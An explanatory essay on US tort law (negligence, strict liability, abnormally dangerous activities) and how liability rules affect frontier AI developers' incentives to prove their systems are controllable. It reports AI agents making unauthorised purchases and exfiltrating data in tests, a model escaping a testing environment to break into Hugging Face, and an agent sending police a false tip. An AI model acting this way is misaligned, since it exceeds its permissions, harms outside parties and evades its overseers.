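# Predictability in liability law and the incentive to show that AI can be controlled

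## What liability law asks about prediction and control

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. It covers car crashes, faulty ladders and chemical spills, as well as harm from artificial intelligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that all companies, including frontier AI developers (those that train the most capable general-purpose models), owe reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk.

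Many tort cases depend on how predictable a danger was and whether care could have prevented it. An AI developer holds much of the evidence on both points, including tests, audits and monitoring records that help show whether its system behaves as intended. This alignment evidence may show a court that the developer was careful, but it may also show that the developer knew of a danger and released the system anyway. If liability depends on how predictable a technology is, does a developer gain by proving control or by leaving it unproven?

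Predictability here means how well people can predict what a technology will do. Lawyers also call the law predictable when a firm can tell in advance how a court will rule. But a firm may know exactly which rule applies to it and still have little idea what its system will do.

### Negligence and foreseeability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a plaintiff in a US state court must establish five elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury. Foreseeability, the legal form of predictability, is relevant to duty, breach and proximate causation. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected that kind of harm.

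A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any duty. In the classic case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured a bystander some distance away. Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because she stood outside the zone of foreseeable danger. Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to everyone and that foreseeability is a question of proximate cause, which a jury can weigh. American courts have never fully settled the disagreement. Most states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but Arizona and Wisconsin do not. The choice matters to a developer because a ruling of no duty ends the claim before a jury weighs any evidence of care.

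The jury usually decides whether a defendant breached its duty. It considers how likely and severe the foreseeable harm was and what precautions the defendant could have taken. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula, which *Operational Agency* (2026) applies to AI safeguards. A defendant breaches its duty if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If a $1 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, leaving it out is a breach, because the expected loss is $5 million. For an AI developer, B might be the cost of content filters or human oversight. The jury judges the risk, not the outcome. In an example Abungu takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent.

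Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. A plaintiff who alleges that the defendant failed to run tests must therefore show that the tests would have prevented the harm, which can be difficult. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts often relax this burden when the evidence of negligence is strong.

Proximate cause then excludes liability for remote consequences. The injury must be of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless, and a claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. The outcome depends heavily on how specifically the harm is described, so plaintiffs describe the danger broadly and defendants describe the exact sequence of events. The parties in the chatbot lawsuits now argue this way about AI errors.

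### Liability without fault, and its limits

Strict liability is liability for harm caused even when the defendant took all reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour must pay, however well he built the fence. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky despite reasonable care. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) treats predictability as central to strict liability and products liability as well as to negligence.

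Products liability covers harm from defective products. If a kettle leaves the factory with a cracked handle and scalds its buyer, the manufacturer is liable even if its inspectors were careful. Claims about a product's design are often closer to negligence, because many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Products liability applies only to products that someone sells or distributes, so it does not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, as Ramakrishnan notes, though negligence still applies.

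Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually when a defendant consciously disregarded a known risk. If a company's own tests showed its heater catching fire and the company sold it unchanged, it might owe punitive damages in addition to the victim's hospital bill.

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe, and damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. A developer worth less than $1 trillion loses everything it has whether its model destroys $1 trillion or $5 trillion of property.

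### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Three abilities are easy to confuse: predicting that a kind of harm will occur, predicting the particular failure, and preventing it. Suppose an AI agent handles an office's purchasing by reading email, filling in order forms and spending the company's money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's strongest models, reports test results for agents working in messaging, email, browsing and sales software. Without special instructions, the model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%. The tests were deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so failures should be less common in ordinary use. Anyone who deploys a purchasing agent widely should still expect some payments that nobody approved.

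The developer cannot use that to predict a particular error, such as the agent misreading a forwarded message and ordering forty chairs. A forecast also does not provide a remedy. OpenAI ran the tests again with a confirmation policy, which instructs the model to stop and get approval before certain actions. Unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%. Data exfiltration, the transfer of private information to somewhere it does not belong, was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Training had reduced unauthorised transactions more than the policy did. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them at a rate of 38.0% without the policy.

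Controllability is how far a developer can keep a system's behaviour within intended limits, and correct or stop it when it leaves them. A system can be statistically predictable and still be uncontrollable. Life insurers, for example, can forecast how many policyholders will die next year, but they cannot tell which ones or prevent the deaths. Control is also possible without prediction, as when a hard limit of $200 in the payment system contains the purchasing agent's mistakes even if nobody foresaw them.

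Statistical prediction of AI misbehaviour already works to a useful degree. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the method beat the simple assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories, and it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one behaviour that occurred at a rate of 35.2. Rare failures are even harder to predict, because one that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language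 Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the worst queries to as many as a thousand times more queries than they tested.

OpenAI also applied the simulation method to its coding agent, on more than 54,000 internal tasks, and forecast about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of a "severity 3" flag: behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". So a developer can forecast how often its agent will do things its users do not expect. Since foreseeability depends on the defendant's position, such a forecast makes it hard for the developer to call that kind of harm unforeseeable.

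Lior reports that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Even if this is true, they may still be liable, because a court may require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular failure. A developer could instead concede that it foresaw the harm and argue that no known precaution would have prevented it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks the developer would not be negligent in such a case, because it omitted no precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the system can itself be negligent. He relies on drug cases, in which a company can breach its duty by marketing a medicine too harmful for anyone to use, so his argument is still untested on an AI model. He looked for AI developers who had defended a suit over misaligned behaviour by calling it impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers who were sued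 argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

### What the firm expects to pay

The simplest model of the incentive uses two quantities, the probability of harm *p* and the loss *H* if harm occurs. A strictly liable firm expects to pay *pH*, which is $1 million for a 1% chance of a $100 million loss. A firm under negligence expects to pay *pH* only if its care falls below the legal standard. If it meets the standard, it pays nothing and victims bear the remaining risk.

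The two rules give a firm reason to seek different evidence. Under strict liability, it gains from any finding that helps it lower *p*, whether or not the finding would persuade a judge. Under negligence, it gains from evidence that its care was adequate, and the threat of damages gives it little reason to study the remaining risk.

Victims must also be able to trace the harm to its source. If they can do so only with probability *t*, the strictly liable firm expects to pay *tpH*, and it can save money by making harm harder to trace (lowering *t*) instead of less likely (lowering *p*). In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can either publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, or offer access through its own servers, which can log each use. If the developer publishes the weights, a victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to link the attack to the model. Under negligence,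 a court might treat the riskier form of release as a breach, which would give the developer a reason to avoid it, but strict liability doesn't add that incentive.

A developer's limited assets also change the calculation. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that is choosing among three safety regimes and faces a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The expected losses below follow from his figures.

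| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Firm's expected loss, capped at its assets | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

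A strictly liable firm that minimises its own costs picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would prevent a further $1.8 billion of expected harm for an extra $190 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better, because more care improves the firm's chance of escaping liability. His figures support this for the advanced regime. If a court would clear a firm that ran it, the firm would spend $50 million and expect to pay no damages, rather than bear an expected cost of $60 million. On the same figures, the incentive is too weak to justify the comprehensive regime, although he thinks it extends that far. That regime costs $200 million, and the firm's expected loss if it does nothing is only $100 million.

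### What the insurer charges

An insurer that takes over the liability sets its premium by adding loadings to the expected loss. Some loadings cover administration, profit and the capital it holds against a bad year. Another, the ambiguity loading, is the extra premium it charges because it does not know the probability of loss.

Suppose again that *H* is $100 million. If a long claims history puts *p* at 1%, the expected loss is $1 million. If the insurer knows only that *p* is between 0.5% and 3%, it may price the policy as though *p* were 2.5% and charge the customer $1.5 million more. Tests that narrowed the range to between 0.8% and 1.2% could remove most of that surcharge without making the system any safer, but testing could also show that *p* is 3%.

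Insurers of AI have to predict how the law will treat AI as well as how the technology will behave. In the insurance trade press article *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas identifies foreseeability and causation as the points where unpredictable models strain existing tort law. Insurers also usually cap what they will pay, as van der Merwe et al. observe, so a policy alone does not ensure that an otherwise judgment-proof firm can pay for a catastrophe.

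### Four questions for each case

Whether evidence of control is worth producing depends on the legal regime, and regimes can be compared on four questions. One is what, if anything, a court must decide about prediction and control. It may have to decide whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, whether anyone could have prevented it, or only whether the defendant's activity caused it.

With AI, the developer produces most of the evidence. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with a public collection of chats, as an outside auditor might, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

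A worrying test result can lead a firm to make a repair, but a plaintiff may later use it to prove that the firm knew of the risk and to ask for punitive damages. Under some rules, a firm may therefore prefer not to run the test.

Good evidence that an AI system can be controlled might save its developer money by supporting a successful legal defence, lowering insurance premiums or qualifying the developer for a safe harbour, a rule that limits or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. Where none of these is available, a developer that tests thoroughly bears the expense, and a competitor that tests less can charge lower prices.

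## Blasting, aircraft and rail tank cars: when an activity is abnormally dangerous

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Mill owners had a reservoir built on their land, and its water broke into a disused mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. According to *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999), the contractors who did the work were probably careless, but the mill owners did not know about the old mine workings and were not negligent themselves.

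They had to pay anyway. Justice Blackburn, in the court below the House of Lords, wrote that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later judges took to mean unusual or inappropriate ones. Under Blackburn's rule, the owner had to know that the thing would do harm if it got out, but did not have to foresee how it would get out.

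Courts in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected *Rylands* in the 1870s, but by the 1930s nearly half of US states had adopted some version of it.

### Blasting

New York already had a strict rule for explosives. In *Hay v. Cohoes Co.*, a company digging a canal blew rocks against a neighbour's house, and the court held it liable without proof of carelessness. In a second case against the same company, the company offered to show that it had worked "in the best and most careful manner". The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the court upheld that decision because liability depended only on the damage.

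Open Casebook's *Strict Liability*, a collection of teaching cases, reprints *Sullivan v. Dunham* (1900), which applied the rule to an injured person. Contractors clearing land put dynamite under a tall elm. The blast threw a section of the stump 412 feet onto a public road, where it killed 19-year-old Annie Harten. New York's highest court held the contractors liable regardless of how much care they had taken. The court still required proof of negligence when a blast did its damage by shaking the ground or air rather than by throwing debris onto a person or property.

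Most states did not keep that distinction. By 2009 at least 41 had some form of strict liability for blasting, and only two of those clearly limited it to debris, according to *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), a case in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*. Before blasting rock for a bridge project, Maine Drilling & Blasting assured the Dyer family that vibrations would stay below the level that could cause damage. It set off more than 100 blasts, the nearest about 100 feet from the house, and the family found that the basement floor had sunk by as much as three inches. A seismograph the company had placed beside the house recorded six blasts that slightly exceeded a federal guideline. The family's expert testified that even blasts within the guideline could damage the house if it stood on loose fill.

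The Maine court relied on this testimony when it overruled its earlier cases, which had required proof of negligence. The court reasoned that if a blaster can respect the safety limits and still crack a neighbour's foundations, those who benefit from the blasting should pay. The family still had to prove that the blasting caused the damage, so the company's seismograph readings could help them even under strict liability. The readings were also relevant to negligence, because the trial court had accepted the federal guideline as evidence of the standard of care.

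### The three Restatement tests

The Maine court took its new rule from a Restatement. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes Restatements to summarize the common law. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do.

In 1938, the First Restatement imposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities. An activity was ultrahazardous if it was not in common use and carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate.

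The Second Restatement (1977) changed the term to "abnormally dangerous" and gave judges six factors to weigh in its section 520:

- (a) how high the risk of harm is;
- (b) how severe the harm is likely to be;
- (c) whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- (d) how common the activity is;
- (e) whether it suits the place where it happens;
- (f) whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

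The Third Restatement went back to two conditions. Under section 20, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* course outline includes, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Foreseeability is therefore part of the test for strict liability as well as for negligence.

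All three tests depend on how much risk remains after a defendant has taken care, but they assume different amounts of care. If only extraordinary precautions could make an activity safe, it would not have been ultrahazardous under the 1938 test, because the utmost care could eliminate the risk. It could still be abnormally dangerous under the later tests, because reasonable care could not.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should stop requiring an activity to be uncommon before they apply strict liability. He would keep danger as a criterion because he thinks strict liability generally controls risk better than negligence does. A dangerous activity does more total damage as more people take it up, yet under the present tests its popularity is a reason to apply a more lenient rule.

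### The leaking tank car

On 2 January 1979 the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic liquid, into a leased railroad tank car in Louisiana. A week later, workers at a rail yard near Chicago saw fluid gushing from the car's bottom outlet, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes. About a quarter of the load had escaped, and the state ordered the yard's owner, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, to decontaminate the site. Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, puts the cost at $981,022.75. The railroad sued Cyanamid to recover this cost, alleging both negligence and strict liability.

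In the trial ruling, *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, Moran (1987) describes the car as in poor condition, with an open valve, missing bolts and an outlet that had broken at an old weld. Moran thought the railroad appeared to have a very solid negligence claim. He wondered why it had asked for judgment only on strict liability, but he granted that judgment.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) sets out both judges' reasoning. Judge Moran gave most weight to location, because the yard adjoined a residential area and some 3,000 people had to leave. Cyanamid argued that large quantities of acrylonitrile travelled safely every year. Moran replied that care could not eliminate the risk of a spill, and that very few companies shipped the chemical in such bulk.

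Posner, a judge who had helped found the economic analysis of law, reversed the ruling. He thought a court should start with factor (c), whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Where care works, negligence liability gives people enough reason to be careful. Strict liability is useful where care is futile, because it gives the defendant a reason to move the activity, do less of it or give it up. His example was an 1822 case about a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden, where the crowd that rushed to help him trampled the crop. However careful he was, the balloonist could not choose where to land, but he could have flown outside the city.

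In the tank car case, by contrast, Posner concluded that someone's carelessness had caused the leak and that the danger of a spill from a well-maintained car was negligible. He also doubted that strict liability would usefully change the route, because American railroads meet in big cities and a detour around Chicago could mean a longer journey on worse track, with a higher chance of an accident.

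The railroad had made his argument easier by emphasizing the car's poor condition in its briefs, because a leak that looks like the result of bad maintenance also looks more preventable. But when the case went back, the trial court denied the railroad's request for judgment on negligence. Cyanamid produced some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. As Sykes observes, a victim may be unable to recover under negligence when several parties have handled the thing that caused the injury and nobody can tell which was at fault.

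Sykes finds the outcome sensible, partly because the railroad had agreed to take such chemicals through its yard, but he disputes some of the reasoning. When a large risk remains after reasonable care, strict liability gives the injurer a reason to scale back the activity. But it also compensates the victims in full, which removes their reason to move away or protect themselves. A court would need to know which effect is larger, and the judges in this case had no evidence on this.

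### What proof of control is worth

Under Posner's approach, a company can escape strict liability by showing that reasonable care controls the danger. Suppose an accident would cost $100 million, and $200,000 of maintenance a year cuts its annual probability from 1% to 0.01%. A strictly liable company that does the maintenance expects to pay $200,000 a year for the work and $10,000 in damages. If it persuades a court that maintenance makes the activity safe, negligence applies and it expects to pay only the $200,000.

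The same proof then sets the standard of care. The company has shown that $200,000 of maintenance prevents $990,000 of expected harm, so under the Learned Hand formula it breaches its duty if it skips the maintenance. It cannot easily argue in another court that the maintenance was not worth doing.

The change of rule saves the careful company only $10,000, which is the expected harm that care does not prevent. If maintenance cut the probability only to 0.5%, the saving would be $500,000. But the company would then have much weaker evidence of control, and a court would have good reason to keep it under strict liability. For a company that takes care, better evidence makes the change of rule easier to win but less valuable.

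A careless company may gain far more. Under strict liability, a company that skipped the maintenance would expect to pay $1 million a year. Under a negligence rule, if victims could prove negligence in only one case in ten, it would expect to pay $100,000, half the cost of the maintenance. The railroad's trouble in proving who had damaged the tank car suggests that victims could often fail to prove negligence.

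A ruling also covers a whole activity, not just one company. Boston found that most courts define the activity broadly. They ask, for example, whether storing petroleum in underground tanks is abnormally dangerous, not whether storing it in leaking tanks is. One operator's evidence of control can therefore also move careless competitors, who paid nothing for that evidence, from strict liability to negligence.

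A company has little reason to pay for tests showing that it can control a risk if courts will assume so without evidence, and they often do. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions from 35 years and found that plaintiffs rarely won claims for abnormally dangerous activity. Courts usually held that reasonable care could control the risk, and they usually based this on a general belief that very few risks are uncontrollable, not on evidence in the record. They also applied a weaker test than the text of section 520, asking whether care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level rather than eliminate it.

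*Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) blames Posner's opinion for leading courts to avoid strict liability, even for commercial activities that impose high risks on others. His influence was large, but courts were already reasoning in much the same way about aircraft before he wrote it.

### How courts reclassified flying

Lawyers at first thought that nobody could fully control an aircraft. The First Restatement's commentary described even the best aeroplane as "so incapable of complete control that flying creates a risk" to people and property below. A model statute of 1922, which 23 states adopted, made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. The commissioners who proposed it withdrew it as obsolete in 1943. By 1987 only six states still had such a rule, and they applied it to owners but not pilots.

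In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987, reprinted in Open Casebook), a plane with a newly converted engine ran out of fuel and landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage in Seattle, doing $3,199.89 of damage. The Supreme Court of Washington held, five to four, that Crosby had to prove negligence.

Safety was a large part of the majority's reasoning. The judges cited statistics showing that air travel was far safer than car travel. They accepted that a crash could do great harm, but thought that regulation and better technology meant that due care could reduce the danger sufficiently. They reasoned similarly about test flights.

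The judges also reasoned that flying had become common and integral to society, and that passengers already had to prove negligence. Because crashes have so many possible causes, they wanted to place liability on whoever was at fault. The majority did not say how much each reason counted, so the opinion supports the claim that safety helped to change the rule, but not that it did so alone. A California court had put more weight on control in *Boyd v. White* (1954), quoting a legal commentary to the effect that a plane is not inherently dangerous in the hands of a competent and careful pilot.

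Justice Brachtenbach, dissenting in *Crosby*, wrote that the majority's technical information came from outside the trial record and that its safety statistics included scheduled airlines. General aviation, which covers private flying, had an accident rate more than six and a half times as high. That rate had barely improved, from 9.86 accidents per 100,000 hours in 1980 to 9.56 in 1984. He also pointed out that the drafters of the Second Restatement knew how much safer flying had become and still kept strict liability for ground damage, because people on the ground cannot avoid the risk. Crosby, with a claim of about $3,200, now faced a dispute between the plane's owner and a parts manufacturer over why the fuel had run out. The trial judge had expected Crosby's legal costs to far exceed the claim.

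New Jersey kept its old statute, and in *Torchia v. Fisher* (1983) its supreme court applied it to a flying school whose plane a student had stolen and crashed into a house. The court reasoned that strict liability could be justified even if flying was no longer ultrahazardous, because owners could often bear the loss better than victims and because negligence in a crash is hard and expensive to prove. A better safety record therefore did not end strict liability for aircraft in every state.

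Cox Aircraft benefited from evidence about aviation in general. The majority relied on published accident statistics and federal regulation. The company did not have to show that its own plane was safe, even though the regulator had not yet certified the plane's fuel system.

### When an accident destroys the evidence

Fifteen years earlier, the same court had imposed strict liability on companies that haul gasoline. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (Hale, 1972), a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons came loose from its truck, crashed through a fence and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, a 17-year-old on her way home from work, drove into the spilled gasoline and died in the explosion.

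To prove it had taken care, the trucking company produced service and repair records, showed that the trailer had passed government spot checks, and argued that even a very careful inspection would not have revealed the weakness in the metal. The jury found for the company, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial on damages alone, which made the evidence of care irrelevant.

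One of Hale's reasons was that thousands of gallons of gasoline on a highway are extremely dangerous whatever care the haulier takes. Another was that a gasoline fire will probably destroy the evidence of why the load escaped, so a victim who had to prove negligence would often fail through no fault of her own. Hale quoted the legal scholar Cornelius Peck, who made the same point about dynamite, falling aircraft and exploding nuclear reactors.

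Posner used this point to distinguish the tank car from the gasoline truck. The acrylonitrile had not exploded, so investigators could still examine the valve and the weld. A company can therefore weaken the case for strict liability by keeping good records of its failures, even if it fails just as often. A flight recorder that survives a crash weakens part of Hale's argument, for example. But it may also prove that the airline was at fault, so the airline gains from the record only if it has usually been careful.

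### Tigers and dogs

An owner's liability for an animal can depend on what the owner knows about that particular animal, unless the animal is wild. In *Franken v. City of Sioux Center* (1978), another case in Open Casebook, an Iowa city kept a Bengal tiger called Stubby in Arnold Franken's warehouse. The mayor, several children and other visitors had petted Stubby without injury. Franken put his hand into the cage and the tiger seized it.

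The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable even if he reasonably believes that the animal is tame. The law treats him as knowing the dangers normal to the species, so he gains nothing by avoiding evidence about his own animal. He also cannot use its good behaviour to have the claim judged under negligence instead.

The city's precautions did matter to another of Franken's arguments. He argued that he could assume the tiger was tame if the city had treated it as tame, and he wanted the judge to tell the jury so. The court refused because the city had kept the tiger caged at all times and pushed its food through the top of the cage with a stick. Franken still won a new trial because the judge had not properly explained to the first jury when a victim loses his claim by knowingly accepting a danger.

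Under the common law, the owner of a dog or other domestic animal is generally strictly liable for an injury only if she knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Otherwise the victim must prove negligence. If an owner pays a trainer to assess her dog and learns that it is aggressive, she will be strictly liable for a later bite, but if she never asks, she may be liable only for negligence. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem in frontier AI, where he expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating new risks.

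The dog owner's advantage has limits. If her dog regularly snaps at visitors, she has reason to know about it whether or not she consults a trainer, and a warning might help her prevent an expensive injury. Many state legislatures have also made owners strictly liable for dog bites, regardless of what they knew. Under those statutes, having the dog assessed no longer deprives her of a legal defence.

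## The proposal to hold frontier AI developers strictly liable

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI developers should pay for the harm their systems do even if they took reasonable precautions, as the law requires of people who blast rock or keep tigers. His summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two faults in current US law that he would change: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages.

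Ramakrishnan disagrees, and would keep negligence as the main standard but make it easier for victims to win. He notes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The dispute goes back to 2024, when he, van der Merwe and Anderljung described tort law as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers create risks for other people.

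### Failures that no known precaution prevents

Weil objects to negligence mainly because it does not cover dangers that remain after a developer has done everything it knows how to do. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript from which Ramakrishnan quotes, he describes AI failures that come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If the victim cannot identify a precaution that the developer failed to take, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability the developer would pay, so it would have a reason to delay the release, limit it or fund research into better precautions. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the same question about companies that use AI agents as well as those that build them.

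Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent. If he were strictly liable, he would take the detour only when it was worth more to him than the added risk to others. Weil sees the decision to release a frontier model in much the same way.

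Ramakrishnan thinks the comparison fails. Social norms allow people to drive for pleasure, but they do not allow a company to release a system that may steal from strangers, even if nobody can predict when it will. The release could count as too much of a risky activity or as a careless way of doing business, and he finds the second description more natural. Jurors would probably never hear of the distinction, since judges ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

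The two scholars still differ over reasonable releases. If a model's benefits clearly exceed its risks and the developer takes every known precaution, but the model injures a bystander anyway, Weil would make the developer pay, while a negligence rule would leave the bystander without compensation.

They also disagree about proof of causation. Weil thinks victims will struggle to show that a skipped test would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan relies on cases such as *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Calabresi held that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury could infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan admits that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs, so a victim's chances could vary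 from court to court.

He would go further when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The victim could then reach a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. A developer would need good testing records to meet that burden, whereas under strict liability those records would not be a defence.

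A negligence trial can also make safety evidence public, because the plaintiff has a reason to investigate what the company knew and did. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls that found private lawsuits had helped to start some recalls. Strict liability weakens this incentive to investigate but does not remove it, because plaintiffs who want punitive damages still look for misconduct.

### Whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous

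Courts might be able to adopt part of Weil's proposal on their own. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, he presents liability law as a framework that can adapt to new technology without new legislation. To impose strict liability under the Third Restatement, a court would have to find that the activity is uncommon and that a high risk of physical harm remains despite reasonable care.

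In his 2024 paper, Weil treats the common usage condition as the easier one because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. He expected more argument about the risk. Using AI is plainly common in 2026, including for programming, research, customer service and health questions, but only a handful of companies still train the most capable models.

Courts have previously distinguished the common use of a product from the uncommon activity that supplies it. Almost everyone used gasoline in 1972, but the Washington court in *Siegler* still imposed strict liability on companies that hauled thousands of gallons of it at a time. In the tank car case, Judge Moran relied on the fact that very few companies shipped acrylonitrile in such bulk, though Posner later reversed him. A developer would instead cite *Crosby*, where the majority thought flying had become common and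 integral to society even though few people own an aircraft. A court that reasoned this way could call frontier development common because so many people depend on its products.

Ramakrishnan expects the common usage condition to become harder to meet as dangerous capabilities spread. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half. Whether the condition is met would then depend largely on how a court defines the activity. Training the most advanced models of the day may stay rare indefinitely, but training models that can break into computer networks may become common. Under the second definition, a developer could escape strict liability because its competitors' models had become just as dangerous. Shavell objects to this result in his argument against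 the common usage condition.

The other condition is hard to meet in cases of misuse. It concerns the risk that remains when everyone is careful, and a terrorist who asks a model for help with a biological weapon is not being careful. Courts have also generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. The Third Restatement's commentary gives the example of guns, where the danger lies in improper use and not in the sale. Weil's argument is therefore stronger for models that misbehave on their own than for models that criminals misuse.

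Renee Henson, another legal scholar, notes in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that the creators of AI admit they do not know its capacities for good or bad. From this she argues that strict liability suits AI, because the victim would not have to prove negligence. Her article treats the use of AI as the activity that may be abnormally dangerous, so the common usage condition is a bigger obstacle to her argument than to Weil's.

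Developers have also learned more about their models since Henson wrote. Ramakrishnan reports that in February 2025 OpenAI described its models as close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that in June 2026 it reported that one had reached that point. A developer that publishes such a finding can no longer claim ignorance of what its model can do, which weakens Henson's reason for strict liability. But the finding also helps a plaintiff show that the risk was foreseeable.

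### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known case in which a misaligned model in internal use at a frontier developer escaped and caused trouble outside the company. Keith Porcaro argues in a July 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press that the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, and he reports that the model breached other services too. The model took fairly benign data, and OpenAI did not find out for nearly a week.

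After this, a frontier developer will find it very hard to argue that nobody could have expected a model to attack an outside company. The argument was already weak because California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk to include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The incident supports Weil's argument less strongly on residual risk. To meet the Restatement's test, a plaintiff would have to show that such escapes remain likely even when developers are careful. If OpenAI could have contained the model with a better testing environment, or noticed the break-in sooner, the incident looks more like negligence, much as the worn-out tank car did to Posner. OpenAI took a week to find out, which suggests carelessness but does not prove it. A court might also decide that copied data is not physical harm, in which case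 Hugging Face could not use this form of strict liability however dangerous the activity was.

More incidents came to light in October. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that an internal Anthropic agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither action had much effect, because the applications were incomplete and the tip went into a spam folder. Anthropic seems to have discovered the incidents only when it reviewed its logs, and it told the governments involved months after the events.

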